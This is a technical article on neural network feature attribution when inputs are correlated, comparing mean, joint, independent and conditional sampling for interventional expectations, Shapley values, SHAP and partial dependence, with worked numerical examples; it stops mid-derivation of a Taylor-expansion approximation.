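# Intervening on one input feature when the features are correlated: neural network attribution and the choice of distribution for the other features

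## Attribution, dependent features and interventions

A feature attribution is a number that expresses how much one input feature contributes to the output of a machine-learning model. Features are the entries of the model's input, such as a patient's age, a loan applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel. A neural network processes them through several layers of arithmetic with learned weights, and researchers can rarely tell from those weights what role any one feature plays. They therefore set one feature to a chosen value, run the network and record what happens to the output. The network only runs on a complete input, so they must also supply values for all the other features. When the features are correlated, there are several defensible ways to choose these values, and they can lead to different attributions for the same network.

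Attribution requires a comparison even for a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$. The obvious attribution for feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this compares $x_i$ with zero, whose meaning depends on how the feature is coded. In their example, which uses height, weight and gender, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no such method is free of assumptions. Dependence between the features requires a further assumption, often a larger one.

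### Dependent features and the data manifold

Two features are dependent when knowing the value of one gives information about the value of the other. For example, someone who learns that a person weighs 120 kg will expect that person to have a high body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). The correlation coefficient $r$ measures the linear part of this dependence on a scale from −1 to 1. The covariance is $r$ multiplied by the two features' standard deviations, so the two are equal when both standard deviations are 1. Features with zero correlation can still be dependent, unless they are jointly normal.

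On a scatter plot of weight against BMI for a large number of people, the points fill a sloping band and leave most of the plot empty. The region where real data lie is called the data manifold, and a combination outside it is off-manifold. Neither a weight of 120 kg nor a BMI of 18 is unusual on its own, but a person with both would be about 2.58 metres tall. The manifold mostly lacks a sharp edge because data thin out gradually. A combination can be anything from slightly rare to physically impossible, and the network will return an output for it either way.

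### Observing a value and setting it

When one feature changes, whether the other features should change with it depends on the kind of change, and causal inference has a notation for the difference. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention, written $do(X_1 = a)$ in Judea Pearl's notation, replaces the equation for $X_1$ with $X_1 = a$ and leaves the other equations unchanged.

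Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, explain the consequences with a small graph. A hidden common cause $Z$ influences three features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the three features together determine an outcome $Y$. No feature causes another. The following equations put numbers on that graph, with each $U$ an independent standard normal noise term (mean 0, variance 1) and the coefficients rounded:

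$$Z = U_0$$
$$X_1 = 0.949\,Z + 0.316\,U_1$$
$$X_2 = 0.949\,Z + 0.316\,U_2$$
$$X_3 = 0.527\,Z + 0.850\,U_3$$
$$Y = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$$

Each feature then has mean 0 and variance 1. The correlations come entirely from $Z$ and are $r_{12} = 0.9$, $r_{13} = 0.5$ and $r_{23} = 0.5$.

Suppose someone observes $X_1 = 2$. A value that high is evidence that $Z$ is high as well: given the observation, $Z$ averages 0.949 × 2, or about 1.9. That in turn raises the average of $X_2$ to 1.8 and the average of $X_3$ to 1.0. The expected outcome $E[Y \mid X_1 = 2]$ therefore mixes what $X_1$ does to $Y$ with what $X_2$ and $X_3$ do to it. Now suppose that someone sets $X_1$ to 2. The equation for $X_1$ is gone, the number 2 is no evidence about $Z$, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ go on varying around 0 as they did before. In formulas, the intervention gives

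$$E[Y \mid do(X_1 = a)] = \int E[Y \mid a, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3,$$

while the observation gives the same integral with $p(x_2, x_3 \mid a)$ in place of $p(x_2, x_3)$. Pearl's back-door criterion justifies the formula for the intervention. Apart from the direct arrow, every path from $X_1$ to $Y$ runs back through $Z$ and then forward through $X_2$ or $X_3$, so holding those two fixed closes it, and nobody needs to measure $Z$. Janzing and colleagues add an observation that is easy to miss. The intervention cuts the tie between $X_1$ and the other features, but the tie between $X_2$ and $X_3$ survives, because the formula contains their joint distribution $p(x_2, x_3)$ and not the product $p(x_2)\,p(x_3)$.

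In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) treat a neural network as a structural causal model, in which each neuron has an equation in terms of the layer below. Substituting out the hidden layers leaves a single equation, $y = f(x_1, \dots, x_k)$, with the inputs as causes and the output as effect. The inputs get their values from noise variables outside the network, and they can be correlated because they may share these variables. The interventional expectation is the average output after $do(x_i = a)$. The attribution is the average causal effect (ACE), which is the interventional expectation minus its average as $a$ ranges over the feature's domain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that setting one input in such a model leaves the distribution of the others unchanged.

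Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions about the data-generating process that authors rarely state. Much of the disagreement over whether attributions are causal goes away once it is clear which system "causal" refers to. Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object from the numbers entered into the program. Typing 120 into the weight field changes the program's output, but not anyone's weight or blood pressure. The code is enough to establish this effect on the output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. An interventional expectation for a network is therefore a claim about the program. To know what losing 20 kg would do for a patient, a doctor needs a causal model of the patient, which the network's attribution does not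 supply.

### The Shapley value and the value function

Setting one feature and averaging over the rest can hide a good deal. In a model as simple as $f = x_1 x_2$, the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$ altogether, and if $x_2$ averages zero the effect can cancel out. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in the early 1950s, deals with this by crediting a feature with its average contribution over all the contexts in which it might arrive. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues explains it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who turn up for work. Employee $i$ adds $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ on joining a group $S$ that is already there, and the Shapley value is the weighted average of these additions over every possible group:

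$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ players. The weight is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three players, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one member, and 1/3 when $S$ contains both other players.

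For an attribution, the features are the players and the model's output is the profit. A company can open with half its staff, but a network has no output for half an input. Someone has to define $v(S)$, the value function, for every set $S$ of known features. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, write it in a general form,

$$v(S) = E_{X_{\bar S} \sim p}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,],$$

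where $x_S$ are the known values and the missing features $X_{\bar S}$ come from a background distribution $p$. The formula for $\phi_i$ is the same for everybody. The choice of $p$ is open, and Sarpong and Commey call the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in this family of methods. When the only known feature is $x_1$, the quantity $v(\{1\})$ is the average output after somebody has set $x_1$ and filled in the rest, so the choice of filling is the same problem here as it is for the ACE.

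### Five ways to fill in the other features

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sort 26 explanation methods by, among other things, how they remove features from a model, such as by setting them to zero, blurring them or training separate models. Five ways of filling in the removed features matter most when features are correlated, and one example can distinguish them. Suppose the three features above, with correlations 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, are inputs to a network that computes $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, and we set $x_1$ to 2. The term $x_1$ contributes 2 under any filling, so the fillings can differ only in how they treat the product $x_2x_3$.

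Mean filling holds every other feature at its average. Both averages are 0, so the output is 2 + 2 × 0 × 0 = 2. This takes one run of the network. The average may be an unrealistic input. For example, if a feature codes gender as 0 or 1, its average usually falls between the two and matches neither code.

The mean-and-covariance approximation starts from the same point and adds a correction for the network's curvature, equal to half the sum of the second derivatives, each multiplied by the matching covariance. The only nonzero second derivative of $f$ is the mixed one for $x_2$ and $x_3$, which equals 2 and appears twice in the sum, once in each order. The ordinary covariance of these two features, computed over the whole dataset, is 0.5. The correction is therefore ½ × (2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 1, and the result is 3.

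Joint sampling takes complete rows of data, sets $x_1$ to 2 in each, runs the network on every row and averages the outputs. Each row keeps its observed pair of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the average of their product is their covariance, 0.5, and the result is 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. This matches the mean-and-covariance approximation exactly because this $f$ is quadratic, which makes a second-order correction exact. For a real network the two would generally differ somewhat. Joint sampling and mean filling always agree for linear models, which *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) singles out as the exception to the rule that one should average over many baselines rather than use the average as the baseline.

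Independent sampling draws $x_2$ from one row and $x_3$ from another. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the two are no longer dependent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, 0 × 0, and the result is 2. Mean filling gives the same result only because of the form of $f$. If the network had a term $x_2^2$, independent sampling would include the variance of $x_2$, while mean filling would omit it.

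Conditional sampling, finally, draws the other features from their distribution given that $x_1$ is 2, roughly as if one kept only the rows in which $x_1$ happens to lie near 2. For normal features the conditional distribution has a closed form, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use for their computations. When the features are standardised and only one of them is known, it reduces to simple arithmetic:

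- the mean of $x_2$ becomes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8;
- the mean of $x_3$ becomes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0;
- the covariance of $x_2$ and $x_3$ shrinks to 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05, since most of what they had in common also shows in $x_1$.

The average of the product is the product of the means plus the covariance, 1.8 × 1.0 + 0.05 = 1.85, so the average output is 2 + 2 × 1.85 = 5.7.

The gap between 2 and 3 comes from the dependence between $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the much larger gap between 3 and 5.7 comes from their dependence on $x_1$. Under the causal graph, 3 is the interventional expectation, $E[Y \mid do(X_1 = 2)]$, and 5.7 is the observational one, $E[Y \mid X_1 = 2]$. Independent sampling gives the wrong interventional expectation in this case because it removes the dependence between $x_2$ and $x_3$, which the intervention preserves.

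One clear advantage of conditional sampling is that it stays where the data are. Among real inputs with $x_1 = 2$, the feature $x_2$ has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of only 0.44. Mean filling sets $x_2$ to 0, more than four standard deviations below that mean. Under joint sampling, only about one draw in six lands within two standard deviations of 1.8. The remaining draws evaluate the network on combinations that were rare or absent in training, and the average of 3 depends largely on them. This is harmless for a formula like $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, but it may not be for a trained network.

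Subtracting a baseline reduces the spread among the five numbers. With mean filling, joint sampling or independent sampling, the average output is $x_1$ plus a constant, and subtracting a baseline computed the same way removes the constant. Over any range of $x_1$ centred on 0, the ACE at $x_1 = 2$ is then 2 for all three methods. They agree because $x_1$ does not interact with any other feature in this network. With an interaction, they can differ. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, joint sampling gives an ACE of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and independent sampling gives 0.

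Full Shapley values show how the choice of distribution affects all three features. We return to $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ and use the input $x = (2,\ 1.8,\ 1)$, which is about as typical as an input with $x_1 = 2$ can be. The value function is as follows.

| Known features | Joint sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | 3 | 5.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 4.86 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 1.5 |
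| $x_1, x_2$ | 2 | 5.6 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 2 | 5.6 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 3.6 | 5.23 |
| all three | 5.6 | 5.6 |

With the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, joint sampling yields attributions of 2 for $x_1$ and 1.3 each for $x_2$ and $x_3$. For the same network and input, conditional sampling yields about 2.5 for $x_1$, 1.9 for $x_2$ and 0.2 for $x_3$. Both sets add up to 4.6, the difference between the output for this input and the average output. Under joint sampling, $x_2$ and $x_3$ share the credit for their product equally. Conditional sampling gives $x_3$ almost no credit, because its value is close to what one would predict from $x_1$ or $x_2$.

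### Names for the same thing

The terms in this literature are easy to confuse, especially "observational", which describes two different methods. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute their approximation from "observational means and covariances", by which they mean the unconditional means and covariances of the dataset. In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues use "observational Shapley values" for values based on conditional sampling. Both usages come from the contrast between observing and intervening, and both are correct on their own terms. But the observational means and covariances of the other features give the interventional answer, which is 3 in the example, whereas an observational Shapley value builds on 5.7.

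Joint sampling is also called "marginal" or "interventional". The 2020 paper calls it an "interventional conditional expectation", meaning that it conditions on an intervention rather than an observed value. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues chose "marginal" and "conditional" to avoid the ambiguity, but the older pair is still in use, as in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). "Joint marginal" has two opposite meanings. Covert and colleagues use it for joint sampling, which keeps the missing features together, and call independent sampling the "product of marginals". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use "Joint-Marginal" for independent sampling and plain "Marginal" for joint sampling. It is safer to go by the formula: $p(x_2, x_3)$ is joint sampling, $p(x_2)\,p(x_3)$ is independent sampling, and $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$ is conditional sampling.

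## Setting one input and drawing the others from the data

Joint sampling gives the interventional expectation if overwriting one input leaves the joint distribution of the other inputs unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive this condition from a causal model of the inputs, and Janzing and colleagues from the way a program receives its data. Both derivations lead to the same formula but support different claims about what the number means.

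### Why the other inputs keep their distribution

In the model of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, inputs may share noise variables, but no arrow runs from one input to another. Any path between two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ therefore goes either back through a shared noise variable or forward through the output. The output is a collider, meaning that the arrows from both inputs point into it, and a common effect does not make its causes dependent unless cases are selected by that effect. Shared noise does make the inputs dependent, which is why they are correlated in the data. But $do(x_i = a)$ deletes every arrow into $x_i$, including those from shared noise variables. No open path remains, so $x_i$ is d-separated from all the other inputs and therefore independent of them (Proposition 2 in their paper).

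Corollary 2.1 expresses the result in terms of probabilities as $P(x_j \mid do(x_i = a)) = P(x_j)$ for every other input $x_j$. This equation covers one input at a time, but sampling the other inputs jointly also depends on how they vary together. In the same model, the equations for the other inputs do not contain $x_i$, and the intervention does not change the noise. Any given draw of the noise therefore produces the same values for all the other inputs as it did before the intervention, so their correlations with one another are preserved.

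This approach assumes that no input causally affects another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of an image, where someone can paint over one patch without changing the neighbouring pixels, even though a common cause had made them similar. The assumption is false for weight and BMI, because a change in a person's weight changes their BMI. It is also false for recurrent networks that feed each output back in as the next input.

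Janzing and colleagues avoid the assumption because their graph keeps true features and program inputs apart. Let $\tilde X_j$ be the $j$-th true feature and $X_j$ the matching input. In ordinary use each input copies its true feature, so the graph has an arrow from every $\tilde X_j$ to its $X_j$, and from every $X_j$ to the output $Y$. The true features may cause one another in any way at all. Overwriting $X_1$ cuts the arrow from $\tilde X_1$ to $X_1$ and no other. Typing a new weight into the program, for example, leaves a separate BMI field as it was. For any set $T$ of overwritten inputs, with $\bar T$ for the remaining ones, it follows that

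$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})],$$

where the average runs over the natural joint distribution of $X_{\bar T}$. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any program.

The result is therefore a claim about the program only. Overwriting one input does not change the others, but this does not determine whose values the others should have. An average over all loan applicants and an average over approved applicants both describe an intervention on the program, applied to different people. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit by defining the average relative to a "background distribution", from which the remaining inputs come.

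### Overwriting a column of the data

With $n$ rows of data, the joint-sampling estimate of the interventional expectation is the average output over all the overwritten rows:

$$\hat E[f \mid do(x_i = a)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} f\bigl(a,\; x^{(r)}_{-i}\bigr)$$

Here $x^{(r)}_{-i}$ is row $r$ without feature $i$. We don't need to fit a distribution, because the rows already contain the dependence between the other features. The following four rows show the procedure for $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. As in the earlier example with this function, the means are all 0 and the covariance of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 0.5.

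| Row | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output as observed | Output with $x_1$ set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last column averages 3, the interventional expectation computed earlier from the covariance. The network's input in the fourth row, (2, −1, −1), is off-manifold because a high $x_1$ never occurs with a low $x_2$ in these data.

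Repeating the calculation for many values of $a$ gives a curve, in this case the straight line $a + 1$. Statisticians call this curve the partial dependence function. Jerome Friedman proposed it in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001) as a way to look at models with too many inputs to plot, and his estimate from the training data is the same average over overwritten rows. He wanted a useful summary of the model and did not present the function in causal terms. He expected the summary to be useful when the effect of the chosen features does not depend too strongly on the others.

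According to Friedman, the curve describes the effect of the chosen features completely in two special cases. If the model is a sum, $f = g(x_1) + h(x_2, x_3)$, averaging over the other features adds a constant to $g$. If it is a product, $f = g(x_1)\,h(x_2, x_3)$, averaging multiplies $g$ by a constant. The second case fails if that constant is zero, because the curve is then flat whatever $g$ looks like. Friedman did not average over the conditional distribution because that average would include apparent effects that come only from the association between the features. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are standardised normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, the partial dependence on $x_1$ has a slope of 1, whereas the conditional average has a slope of 1.9.

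### The individual curves behind the average

Each row contributes a curve to the partial dependence function, and one can plot these curves separately as individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. In *E-CatBoost*, a paper on predicting deaths in intensive care, each ICE curve shows how the prediction for one patient changes with one feature. The name is misleading because an ICE curve involves no conditional distribution. The other features keep the values they have in that row.

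ICE plots show effects that cancel out in the average. For the four rows in the table, $f = x_1x_2$ gives two curves with a slope of 1 and two with a slope of −1, and their average is a flat line at zero. If the curves are parallel, as they are for $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the feature does not interact with the others, and averaging removes only the curves' differences in height.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also use the abbreviation ICE for a related quantity, the "individual causal effect", which is the output for one input with $x_i$ set to $a$, minus the output for the same input unaltered. On an ICE plot, this is the height of one curve at $a$ minus its height at the row's actual value of $x_i$. They average over the other features because interactions with those features can hide the importance of $x_i$ in an attribution based on a single input. But the example of $f = x_1x_2$ suggests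 that averaging can hide just as much, so it seems safer to look at the individual curves before reporting their mean.

One of their experiments used direct sampling and showed a practical limit on overwriting. The network was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, which generates images of handwritten digits from 20 inputs. Ten were on/off variables for the ten digits, and ten were continuous variables for features such as slant or size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues switched on the variable for the digit 8, set one continuous input to values between −3 and 3, drew the other nine at random and averaged the brightness of each pixel. One input controlled rotation and another scaling, while the other eight had no discernible effect. The continuous inputs are independent by design, so the choice between joint, independent and conditional sampling made no difference for them.

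The on/off inputs need different treatment because exactly one of them is on in any valid input. If one takes a row for the digit 3 and sets the variable for 8 to 1, the decoder's input specifies two digits at once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore switched the other digit variables off whenever they switched one on. This departs from Corollary 2.1, under which the others would have kept their distribution. The same problem arises in any dataset that codes a category such as "region" as a group of 0/1 columns. Treating the whole group as a single feature and overwriting all its columns together avoids the problem.

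### Partial dependence as a claim about the world

A partial dependence curve can also estimate a causal effect outside the program, under much stronger assumptions. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) starts from the observation that Friedman's formula is identical to Pearl's back-door adjustment formula. A network trained to predict $Y$ approximates the term $E[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]$ in this formula, and substituting the network for that term gives the partial dependence function.

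Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for the curve to describe the real outcome $Y$. First, the model must predict well. Second, the researcher needs a causal diagram, based on knowledge of the subject, in which the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. This means that none of them is an effect of the feature in question, and that together they block every path to $Y$ that starts with an arrow into that feature. Zhao and Hastie call this a fairly strong requirement. Third, the researcher needs a suitable plot, and they recommend ICE plots when the average is too coarse.

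Their first application uses data on 506 areas of suburban Boston that the economists Harrison and Rubinfeld collected in the 1970s to estimate what people would pay for clean air. The outcome is the median house price, and the feature of interest is the concentration of nitrogen oxides. Zhao and Hastie assume that air pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as the crime rate or the distance to the city centre, because it seems to them more likely that pollution results from those conditions. They trained three models (a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and a Bayesian tree ensemble) and plotted the partial dependence of price on pollution. Predicted prices hardly changed until the concentration reached about 0.67 on the scale of the data, and then they dropped, whereas the original study had assumed a smooth relationship. The curve would look the same whether the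 drop is causal or comes from a confounder that the data do not record, and Zhao and Hastie leave that question open.

They also recount a case that shows how much the two readings can differ. A learning algorithm found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospital policy sent those with asthma directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. For a model that has learned this pattern, changing the asthma input from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk, and an interventional attribution would correctly reflect that. A hospital that used the result to decide who needs less care would endanger patients with asthma.

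### The value function in SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented in 2017, brought joint sampling into general use, in a roundabout way. As Janzing and colleagues recount, Lundberg and Lee defined the value function by conditional sampling, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. This is difficult to compute, so they assumed that the features were independent and replaced the definition with an average over $K$ background rows:

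$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\; x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Setting one input and drawing the others from the data is joint sampling. When the features are dependent, it poorly approximates the conditional expectation in SHAP's definition. Janzing and colleagues argue that joint sampling nevertheless gives the right quantity and that the definition is wrong. They wrote their paper partly to dissuade others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

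When $S$ contains only feature $i$, the formula is the partial dependence function at $x_i$. For larger sets, it is the partial dependence on all the features in $S$, which Friedman's definition already covers. A SHAP value computed in this way is therefore a weighted average of differences between partial dependence functions. Because some of these functions depend on several features, the SHAP value can capture an interaction that the partial dependence on one feature misses. For example, if $f = x_1x_2$ and both features have mean zero and covariance $c$, the partial dependence on $x_1$ is flat, but the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $(x_1x_2 - c)/2$.

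The number of sets $S$ doubles with every additional feature, so SHAP's general-purpose routine, KernelSHAP, evaluates only a sample of them. It then fits an additive model to the results by weighted least squares. For a set of size $|S|$ out of $d$ features, the weight is

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

which strongly favours very small and very large sets. With ten features, a set with one member has 70 times the weight of a set with five. The weights make the coefficients of the fitted model equal to the Shapley values when the sample includes every set.

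For decision trees, the package has a faster routine, TreeSHAP. Zhu and colleagues show that trees are easy to handle because a tree assigns every input to a leaf with a fixed output, so $v(S)$ is the sum of the leaf outputs, each multiplied by the probability that a partly overwritten row ends up in that leaf. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that TreeSHAP offers both an "interventional" version, which is joint sampling, and a "path-dependent" one, and that recent releases use the interventional version by default. Janzing and colleagues noted a change in this direction in 2019. Because defaults have changed, comparing published SHAP values requires checking which version produced them. Gnasso favours conditional sampling for his own purposes but does not regard the default as an error. He thinks that joint and conditional sampling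 estimate different quantities and that the choice between them is still unsettled.

### Linear models

For a linear model, joint sampling gives a simple result that does not depend on the correlations at all. Let $f(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_dx_d$, and write $\bar x_j$ for the background mean of feature $j$. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

$$v(S) = b_0 + \sum_{j \in S} b_jx_j + \sum_{j \notin S} b_j\bar x_j.$$

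Adding feature $i$ to the known set replaces $b_i\bar x_i$ with $b_ix_i$ and leaves every other term alone. The change is $b_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$ for every set $S$, so the weighted average over all sets is the same number:

$$\phi_i = b_i\,(x_i - \bar x_i)$$

A feature with a coefficient of zero receives exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with features that the model does use. (Conditional sampling offers no such guarantee.)

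The formula also gives the same attribution under either coding of gender in the earlier example, where $b_ix_i$ gave 0 or −10 depending on the coding. Suppose half of the background rows are men. If male is coded as 1, the coefficient is −10 and the attribution is −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5. If male is coded as 0, the coefficient is +10 and the attribution is 10 × (0 − 0.5) = −5.

The attribution still depends on the background. If a credit model adds half a point to the score for every \$1,000 of income, and an applicant earns \$50,000, income contributes +5 points against a background of all applicants, whose mean income is \$40,000. Against a background of approved applicants, whose mean is \$70,000, it contributes −10. Both values are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups. Some methods deliberately restrict the background. One that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues include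 in their audit keeps only background rows for which the model's output falls in a chosen range.

The ACE of Chattopadhyay and colleagues uses a different baseline from the Shapley value, so the two can have opposite signs even in a linear model. The ACE is $b_i(a - m_i)$ when values of $a$ are spread evenly across the feature's range, where $m_i$ is the midpoint of the range. If incomes run from 0 to \$400,000 with a mean of \$40,000, an income of \$100,000 has a Shapley value of +30 and an ACE of −50. An even spread is a sensible default when nothing is known about the interventions people will make, but it works poorly for skewed features. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also allow other distributions, or a single reference value chosen by an expert.

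Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi object that comparing features with their means can violate symmetry. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and each is 1 or 2, with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of being 2. For the input (2, 2), the attributions are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$. The function treats the two features identically and their values are equal, yet they receive different credit whenever $p \neq q$. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value farther from its mean should get more credit because it does more to move the output away from its average. Their reply is convincing if the purpose is to explain why an output is unusual, but less so if a user wants to know how the function itself treats its inputs.

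Janzing and colleagues also tested the linear formula numerically. They picked four random features from a dataset of smartphone movement recordings with 561 features and 10,299 rows, fitted a linear model that predicted one of the four from the other three, and compared the computed attributions with $b_i(x_i - \bar x_i)$. Over 1,000 repetitions, SHAP's joint sampling came closer to this target than a package for conditional sampling. The experiment confirms that the software works and shows how far apart the two definitions can be on real data. It can't show which definition is better, because the target was defined as the answer joint sampling should give.

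### Joint and independent sampling

Independent sampling gives the same result as joint sampling whenever the network combines the other features additively. Once $x_i$ has the value $a$, suppose that the output has the form

$$f(a, x_{-i}) = \sum_{j \neq i} g_j(x_j; a).$$

Its average is the sum of the averages of the $g_j$, and each of these depends on the distribution of only one feature, so it does not matter whether the features come from the same row. This holds even if each $g_j$ is nonlinear and includes an interaction with $x_i$. The two methods can differ only if at least two of the *other* features interact with each other. For a product term $c\,x_jx_k$, the difference is $c$ times the covariance of $x_j$ and $x_k$.

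Subtracting a baseline often removes this difference from the ACE, as it did for $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. It remains in Shapley values because their calculation also includes sets in which $x_2$ or $x_3$ is known. For the input (2, 1.8, 1), joint sampling gives attributions of 2, 1.3 and 1.3, and independent sampling gives 2, 1.8 and 1.8. The totals, 4.6 and 5.6, differ because each explains the output's difference from a different baseline. The baseline is 1 under joint sampling, which is the network's average output on real data, and 0 under independent sampling, which is the average for a hypothetical population in which $x_2$ and $x_3$ are unrelated.

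Independent sampling also creates more unrealistic combinations than joint sampling. But it needs only the separate distribution of each feature, which could help if an organisation can share summary statistics but not complete records.

Janzing and colleagues say that all the ideas in their argument appear, at least implicitly, in a 2016 paper by Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick on measuring the influence of inputs in automated decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues cite the same paper as the source of independent sampling. These credits are compatible because both methods break the link between the overwritten features and the rest, which is the step the causal argument supports. Whether the remaining features are drawn together is a separate decision.

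In practice the choice may often matter little. Across five datasets of financial and medical risk, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the two methods largely agreed. Both methods also had average scores of 0.16 and 0.75 on two tests that track the model's confidence as features are removed or restored in order of importance. However, the models were logistic regressions and boosted trees. A logistic regression is additive up to its final transformation, so agreement there is unsurprising. The two methods could differ more on a deep network that relies on interactions between correlated features, a case the study did not cover.

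### Cost and sampling error

With $n$ rows, each value of $a$ requires $n$ runs of the network, so a full set of curves requires $n$ runs for every value of every feature. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Twenty values for each pixel would take about 940 million runs. Using a random 1,000 rows reduces this to about 16 million but adds sampling error.

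The size of that error follows from the usual formula for an average. With $m$ independently drawn rows, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl[f(a, X_{-i})\bigr]}{m}.$$

For $f = x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with standardised normal features and a correlation of 0.5 between $x_2$ and $x_3$, the numerator is 5. The estimate of 3 then has a standard error of 0.22 with 100 rows and 0.07 with 1,000. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased but has a high variance, which they attribute to the curse of dimensionality. This explanation is doubtful because the number of features does not appear in the formula. A network with 784 inputs needs more rows than one with three only if its output varies more. Their complaint about the running time is more plausible.

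An attribution is a difference between two averages, so much of the sampling error also cancels if both averages use the same rows. An unusual row then shifts both averages in the same direction. In the example, the output changes by exactly 2 in every row when $x_1$ goes from 0 to 2, so even a single row gives the correct difference. With a separate sample of 100 rows for each average, the difference would have a standard error of 0.32. Interactions with $x_1$ make the cancellation incomplete, but reusing the rows takes no extra computation and usually reduces the error.

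Shapley values multiply the number of model runs again, because every set of known features needs its own average. With ten features and 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction takes about 100,000 runs to cover all 1,024 sets. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, and sampling them adds error beyond that from the background rows. Conditional sampling has the same number of sets and must also estimate a distribution for each, which is why Janzing and colleagues describe joint sampling as requiring little computation by comparison.

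Organisations that must explain a decision within milliseconds can do most of this work in advance. For their audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict the Shapley values directly, using 100 background rows for each sampling method, so that explaining a new case took a single run. This introduces further error. The second network and a long KernelSHAP calculation agreed on the most influential feature in about 80% of cases for joint sampling, 82% for independent sampling and 63% for conditional sampling.

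## Approximating the effect from observed means and covariances

Joint sampling needs one run of the network for every row of data and every value of the feature. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed a formula that replaces the rows with the means and covariances of the features and uses the network's behavior at a single point. The formula is exact if the network is quadratic in the other features. For other networks, the error may be negligible or large enough to reverse the sign of an attribution.

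### Expanding the network around the mean

Suppose someone sets feature $i$ to $a$. Let $\mu$ be the input that has $a$ in position $i$ and the mean of each other feature everywhere else. Near $\mu$, a smooth network is close to its second-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(x) \approx f(\mu) + \nabla f(\mu)^T (x-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^T H\,(x-\mu)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(\mu)$ lists the network's first derivatives at $\mu$, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives there. The next step is to average both sides over the other features. The first term is a constant. The second averages to zero because $x - \mu$ does. In the third, each second derivative $H_{jk}$ multiplies the product $(x_j - \mu_j)(x_k - \mu_k)$, whose average is the covariance $C_{jk}$. This leaves

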